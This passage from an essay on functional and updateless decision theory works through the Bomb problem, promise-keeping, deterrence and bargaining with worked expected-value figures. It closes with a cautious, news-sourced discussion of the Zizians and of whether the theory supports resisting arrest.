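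The commenter proposes a fairer test, with a $1,000 fine in place of the bomb and a less accurate predictor. If the predictor errs once in a hundred cases, the average cost is $10 for always taking Left and $99 for taking Right whenever the fine is in Left. An FDT agent therefore takes Left even when it sees the fine there, and loses $1,000 when it could have lost $100.

This is much less horrifying than burning to death, but it still looks like a mistake for the same reason. A bias about tiny probabilities also can't explain the reaction to an agent that already sees the bomb, because that agent faces a certain death that it can avoid for $100.

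Yudkowsky and Soares call some of their own conclusions odd, and they grant that enough oddness might be evidence that FDT will do badly in some fair problem nobody has thought of yet. Agents that would take Left in Bomb do better on average, so Bomb isn't evidence of that kind. It tests whether average performance is still the right standard once the agent knows which case it is in.

### The best policy beforehand

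In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski defends taking Left without relying on any doubt about the agent's situation. Demski points out that Left is the best policy given the probabilities that define the problem. An agent that complains about the bomb is like a gambler who accepted excellent odds, lost, and then called the bet irrational.

Demski also holds that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it. If the story contained only a bomb in Left and a $100 charge for Right, an FDT agent would take Right. Once they have seen the bomb, CDT and EDT agents treat that story and MacAskill's as the same problem, but an FDT agent treats them as different because only MacAskill's includes a predictor who responds to what the agent would do.

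MacAskill doubts that the prior is the right standard. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the prior supports this choice, because the best policy to choose beforehand is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. Bomb is different because the agent's response to seeing a bomb affects how likely it is to see one.

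This defence works just as well if the agent is certain that it is real and that the bomb will kill it, because the comparison doesn't depend on those beliefs. For the same reason, the defence won't persuade anyone who thinks the comparison should depend on them. Unlike the gambler, who has already lost the bet and can't take it back, the agent can still choose Right.

Schmied applies the "commitment theory" from the previous section to Bomb, imagining a person who weeps, reaches for Right and then takes Left out of loyalty to their past self. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether anyone could do this.

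The recommendation in Procreation is harder to defend in either way. The agent in Bomb existed before it saw the boxes and could have approved the policy then. In Procreation, the agent did not exist before its father made his choice, so it has no past self that could have made a commitment or benefited from one. One can still calculate which policy would have been best by a prior that allows for the agent never existing, but nobody could have chosen that policy on the agent's behalf.

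Achmiz would pay the driver in the hitchhiker case but take Right in Bomb. The hitchhiker has received something worth far more than the payment, whereas an agent who takes Left in Bomb gives up its life and gets nothing. Gauthier's 1994 theory, described earlier, makes the same distinction, since it requires people to carry out a plan only if they still expect to end up better off than if they had never adopted it.

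This position breaks Guaranteed Payoffs in the city, but it avoids the verdicts that most disturb FDT's critics and doesn't depend on doubt about what is real. An agent that follows it never burns to death in Bomb, but it almost always pays $100 there and loses $1,000 to every accurate blackmailer, because predictors can foresee its choices.

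## Whether the theories license breaking ordinary norms

FDT and UDT revise some norms of rational choice, which concern how an agent's acts should fit its own beliefs and desires. Whether they also permit cheating, lying or revenge is a separate question, because moral and social norms concern how people should treat one another. An act can break one kind of norm without breaking the other. An agent that takes Left in Bomb breaks a common rule of rational choice but wrongs nobody, since it is the last person in the universe. A hitchhiker who keeps the $1,000 once in the city breaks a promise while following the usual rules of rational choice.

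### Which rules of choice change

Causal dominance is the rule that an agent should never choose an act if another act would turn out better no matter what is true of the things its act can't affect. An FDT agent breaks this rule when it takes one box or cooperates with its twin. An EDT agent does too, so breaking the rule isn't unique to the logical theories.

FDT and UDT agents also break the rule of judging options by one's current beliefs, since they compare policies using their prior.

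A related rule is to ignore outcomes that can no longer happen. Someone who meets Omega after the coin lands heads normally needs to know only what will follow from paying and from refusing. A UDT agent must also know what Omega would have done on tails.

| Rule | CDT | EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected utility | yes | yes | yes |
| Respect causal dominance | yes | no | no |
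| Judge options by current beliefs | yes | yes | no |
| Ignore outcomes that can no longer happen | yes | yes | no |
| Carry out the plan that looked best beforehand | not always | not always | yes |

(The last column describes agents that choose whole policies by a fixed prior.)

No hitchhiker can follow all five rules. A hitchhiker who respects causal dominance keeps the money after reaching the city, which means abandoning the plan that looked best in the desert.

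A UDT agent still maximizes expected utility and obeys a weaker form of dominance. It never picks a policy if another would do better in every world its prior allows, as long as its policy isn't evidence about which world it is in. This weaker rule doesn't settle counterfactual mugging, because refusing Omega does better on heads and paying does better on tails.

### Where the values come from

None of these changes specifies what an agent should want. The U in the FDT formula stands for whatever the agent values, so a saint and a thief could both follow FDT, just as both could follow CDT. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier's theory likewise allows desires for one's own welfare, for other people's welfare, or for obedience to universal moral laws.

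Rejecting causal dominance doesn't require giving up honesty. An agent that hates lying can assign a large loss of utility to each lie, and will then usually tell the truth under any of these theories.

However, a UDT agent will sometimes make an odd exception to a norm. Suppose Omega flips a coin and, on heads, asks the agent to tell one lie. On tails, Omega puts the agent in a position where it has to tell ten lies, unless it would have lied on heads. If every lie counts equally, the agent lies when the coin lands heads, even though this prevents no actual lie. A person who regards lying as forbidden, not merely bad, would refuse. An updateless agent treats a moral rule as one more quantity to trade between possibilities, but most people who hold such rules don't understand them that way.

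### How good a judge the driver must be

A selfish FDT agent has a reason to keep a promise when someone's treatment of it depended on a prediction that it would. The prediction can be surprisingly poor. Let q be the probability that the hitchhiker's driver is right, both about people who would pay and about people who wouldn't. On the earlier figures, the average losses are:

Pay: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000

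Keep the money: q × $1,000,000

Paying is the better policy if

q > 1,000,000 / 1,999,000

which is about 50.03%. A driver who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

In mechanical blackmail, by contrast, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer less than 0.1% of the time. Once the blackmail letter arrives, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying, and a policy of refusing can save at most $1,000. In the city, paying costs $1,000, and a policy of paying can save the agent's life. The theories therefore support keeping an inexpensive promise even when the other party has only a slight ability to predict the agent, but they support refusing at ruinous expense only when prediction is nearly perfect.

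The driver's accuracy is a slightly misleading measure, because the case for paying depends on how much more often he rescues people who would pay than people who wouldn't. If he rescues 90% of those who would pay, paying is worthwhile only if he rescues fewer than 89.91% of those who wouldn't. A selfish FDT agent therefore has no reason to pay a kind driver who picks up everyone.

The driver must also be responding to the agent's reasoning. If he judges by clothes or accent, he may be right 90% of the time, but deciding differently at the cash machine wouldn't have changed either. The agent should then keep the money, for the same reason that an FDT agent takes both boxes when the predictor only checks nationality.

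### Ordinary promises

Few promises are as good a bargain as a life for $1,000. Suppose someone needs $100 today, and having it today is worth $120 to them. They can borrow it from a stranger they will never meet again, with no contract and no witnesses. The stranger lends only to people he expects to repay him, and is right with probability q. On average, the borrower gains:

Repay: q × $20

Don't repay: (1 − q) × $120

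Repaying is the better policy only if q, the lender's accuracy in predicting repayment, is above 6/7, or about 86%. With a lender who is right 60% of the time, an agent who would repay gains $12 on average and an agent who wouldn't repay gains $48, so a selfish FDT agent borrows the money and keeps it.

In general, if the other person's trust is worth B and keeping the promise costs C, the required accuracy is

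q > 1 / (2 − C/B)

The predictive accuracy needed for FDT to recommend keeping a promise rises from one half, when keeping it would use up almost none of the benefit, towards certainty, when keeping it would use up the whole benefit. FDT therefore supports far fewer promises among people who predict one another badly than the hitchhiker case suggests.

Most borrowers still repay their debts, because courts, reputation and affection give them reasons that a CDT agent also recognizes. FDT gives a selfish agent an extra reason to repay only when someone has predicted the agent's behavior well enough.

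That extra reason applies even when the act is secret or the other person has died. Suppose a dying man leaves a friend $50,000 because the friend privately promised to spend $10,000 looking after his garden. After the man dies, nobody will know whether the friend keeps the promise. A selfish CDT agent keeps the $10,000, because it no longer has anything to gain from looking after the garden. An FDT agent also considers how the man decided to leave the money. It looks after the garden if the man would have left the money only to someone he expected to keep the promise, and if his judgement of such things was right more than about 56% of the time.

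Here the selfish FDT agent behaves better than a person who keeps promises only to protect their reputation. But if the man was a poor judge of character, or so fond of his friend that he would have left the money regardless, the agent neglects the garden. Most people would say that it owes a trusting friend more, or at least no less. Under FDT, a selfish agent has the least reason to keep its word to the people who are easiest to fool.

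An agent that followed MacIntosh's advice to change its preferences first would avoid this result. It would care more about keeping promises than about its original goals, so it would look after the garden however poor the dead man's judgement was.

### What a promise adds

The moral norm works differently. *A Paradox of Promising* (Smith 1997) starts from the fact that a promise can make an otherwise wrong act obligatory. In one example, a dean persuades an excellent chemist to head the chemistry department by promising the department three new posts that other departments need more. Once the chemist arrives, the dean seems obliged to provide them.

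This power can be abused. Another dean wants the classics department to hire her cousin. Classics has little need for the money, so giving it to them would ordinarily be wrong. She promises it to them anyway, and now seems obligated to do what she wanted to do all along. The power has limits, since a promise to commit murder doesn't make murder right. But Smith argues that a system of moral rules can avoid the problem completely only if it gives no moral value to keeping promises.

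FDT gives promises no value of their own, but it treats the two deans differently. If the chemist comes only because she correctly foresees that she will get the posts, her coming depends on what the dean later decides, so he has a reason to provide them. The classics department did nothing in return for the promise it received, so that promise gives the other dean no new reason to pay. But if the other dean cares more about her cousin than about the university, she will pay without needing an excuse.

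FDT treats honesty similarly. Smith describes an undercover police officer who promises a Mafia boss to kill a rival and takes the payment as evidence, but never intends to kill him. The promise seems permissible, and it works because the boss can't tell it is a lie. An FDT agent would lie too. If the boss could read minds, the officer could get the evidence only by being willing to kill, and an officer who valued the rival's life more than the conviction would give up the plan. FDT therefore gives an agent a reason to be sincere with people who can detect lies, but not with people who can't, unless the agent already cares about them or about the truth.

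### Following a rule that others may not follow

An updateless agent can look like a moralist who keeps a rule even when breaking it would do more good. Immanuel Kant, for example, held that it is wrong to borrow money by promising to repay it without meaning to, and argued that if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises. A rule consequentialist reaches a similar verdict by asking which rules would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them.

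The resemblance is limited. An FDT agent considers what would change with the output of its own decision function, which doesn't include most borrowers' choices, rather than what would happen if everyone did the same. It then ranks the results by its own values, not by the good of all. A selfish FDT agent wouldn't repay the $100 to the lender who was right 60% of the time, but a Kantian would. An updateless agent would be sure to agree with a rule consequentialist only if the agent cared about everyone equally and everyone reasoned as it did.

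Shared reasoning can matter even when nobody predicts anyone else's choice. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier's argument for cooperating doesn't apply to prisoners who cannot influence each other by forming intentions. An FDT agent still cooperates with its twin in that situation. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, for similar reasons, FDT agents form successful voting coalitions and deny that voting is irrational.

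Suppose voting costs someone $20 worth of time, their candidate's victory is worth $1,000 to them, and a single vote has one chance in 100,000 of deciding the election. For a selfish CDT agent, voting is worth one cent, so it stays home. Now suppose 5,000 supporters of the same candidate decide whether to vote by the same reasoning. An FDT agent treats its choice as settling all their votes, which together have about a 5% chance of deciding the result. Voting is then worth $50, so it votes.

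The other candidate's supporters may also reason this way. If 4,000 of them do, the agent's decision to vote brings out those 4,000 too. The net gain is then 1,000 votes, worth about $10, which is less than the $20 cost of voting, so the agent stays home. With equal numbers on each side, everyone who reasons this way would be better off if they all stayed home. Whether FDT supports voting therefore depends on how many people on each side share the agent's procedure, and nobody knows how to count them. Many people vote out of habit or civic duty, and a selfish FDT agent can stay home while they do.

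Voting doesn't require FDT either. If a million citizens would each gain $1,000 from the candidate's victory, a CDT agent that cared about them all equally would value its vote at $10,000.

### Retaliation

The reasoning that makes an agent keep a promise even when doing so sets back its goals can also make it carry out a threat under the same conditions. MacIntosh describes the deterrence paradox, in which the leader of a superpower faces an enemy who may launch a nuclear attack. The leader wants to minimize harm to people on both sides. The only way to make an attack less likely is to sincerely intend to retaliate, because the enemy can see through a bluff. If the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating will only kill more people.

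Suppose an attack would kill ten million people and retaliation another ten million. The chance of an attack is 50% if the leader wouldn't retaliate and 10% if the leader would. The expected deaths are:

Retaliate: 0.1 × 20 million = 2 million

Don't retaliate: 0.5 × 10 million = 5 million

After an attack, a UDT agent in the leader's position retaliates and kills ten million people. It does this because a policy of retaliating made the attack less likely, even though it wants nobody to die and the deaths will save no one. A CDT agent with the same values doesn't retaliate, though it would bind itself beforehand to retaliate if it could.

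In 1984 Gauthier also recommended retaliation, and some critics thought this refuted his view on keeping promises. In his 1994 theory he still recommended keeping promises but no longer recommended retaliation, because carrying out a failed threat leaves a person worse off than if they had never made it.

According to MacIntosh, the 1994 theory draws the line awkwardly, ruling out what looks like an ordinary promise because it has the structure of a threat. Suppose another player will be 80% likely to cooperate first in a prisoner's dilemma, provided the agent makes certain that it will cooperate second. With the payoffs from the first section, this promise is worth $800,000 on average, against $1,000 if both defect. But one time in five, the agent must cooperate after seeing the other player defect, and it gets nothing. A UDT agent makes the promise and keeps it, even when the other player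 defects.

An updateless agent judges both the promise and the threat by their average results, so it can't accept the promise and reject the threat on principle. It can still reject particular threats. With the figures above, a readiness to retaliate is justified only if it more than halves the chance of an attack. If the enemy responds only to speeches and missile counts, and couldn't tell a sincere threat from a bluff, retaliating would add deaths without having prevented any. In that case, an FDT agent would threaten to retaliate but wouldn't do so if attacked.

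Refusing to compromise can pay in the same way. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept or reject the proposal. If the other rejects it, neither gets anything. A proposer who knows that the responder accepts anything will keep $8 and offer $2. Some supporters of logical decision theories would accept such an offer slightly less than five times in eight, so that the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 an even split would bring. If a fraction k of proposers foresee this and offer $5, while the rest offer $2 regardless, the responder's averages are about:

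Always accept: $2

Sometimes reject: k × $5 + (1 − k) × 5/8 × $2

Rejecting the $2 offer some of the time earns more than always accepting it if more than a fifth of proposers can foresee the policy. Always rejecting it earns more than always accepting only if more than two fifths can. Unless all proposers can foresee the policy, rejecting some of the time also earns more than always rejecting, because the responder still accepts some of the $2 offers. The danger described earlier, of two agents that have each committed to standing firm, remains if they disagree about which split is fair.

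### The Zizians

People arguing about these theories sometimes bring up violence linked to the Zizians, a group named after Jack LaSota, called Ziz, whom authorities describe as its leader. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports six deaths linked to the group since 2022, including those of a California landlord and a US Border Patrol agent. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

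The criminal charges are accusations, and several cases remain unresolved. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported in February that seven members were in jail awaiting trial. In June, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents, which she has denied. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering the Border Patrol agent and could face the death penalty. *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (Keays, 2026) reported in September that the judge had set the next hearing for 23 November. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that LaSota will represent herself against a federal gun charge.

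The connection to decision theory is weaker than people have argued online. Associated Press reports carried by ABC News and WHYY describe shared beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence, but neither mentions decision theory. People online have speculated that members resisted the police because of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT.

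One argument for resisting arrest is that someone who would fight any arrest gives the police a reason not to attempt one, and should therefore fight even after the police have arrived. This argument can be tested against Yudkowsky's one-sentence version of the theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which is to choose as though controlling the output of an abstract computation. That rule leads to fighting only if the decision to attempt an arrest depends strongly enough on the computation's output.

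Suppose that fighting the police is a hundred times as bad for a suspect as submitting to arrest, since it may get them killed or imprisoned for life. A policy of fighting is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than 99 of every 100 attempts to arrest them. Police officers rarely know how a particular suspect reasons, and when they expect violence they usually send more officers. They also have reasons to make arrests besides expecting suspects to submit, unlike the blackmailer, who writes only to people she expects to pay. Fighting therefore fails the theory's test even for someone who cares about nobody else, and it fails by more for someone who values the officers' lives.

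If the police stayed away from anyone they predicted would fight, and their predictions were rarely wrong, FDT would instead recommend fighting to a person with no concern for others. CDT would also recommend violence to such a person wherever it had useful effects.
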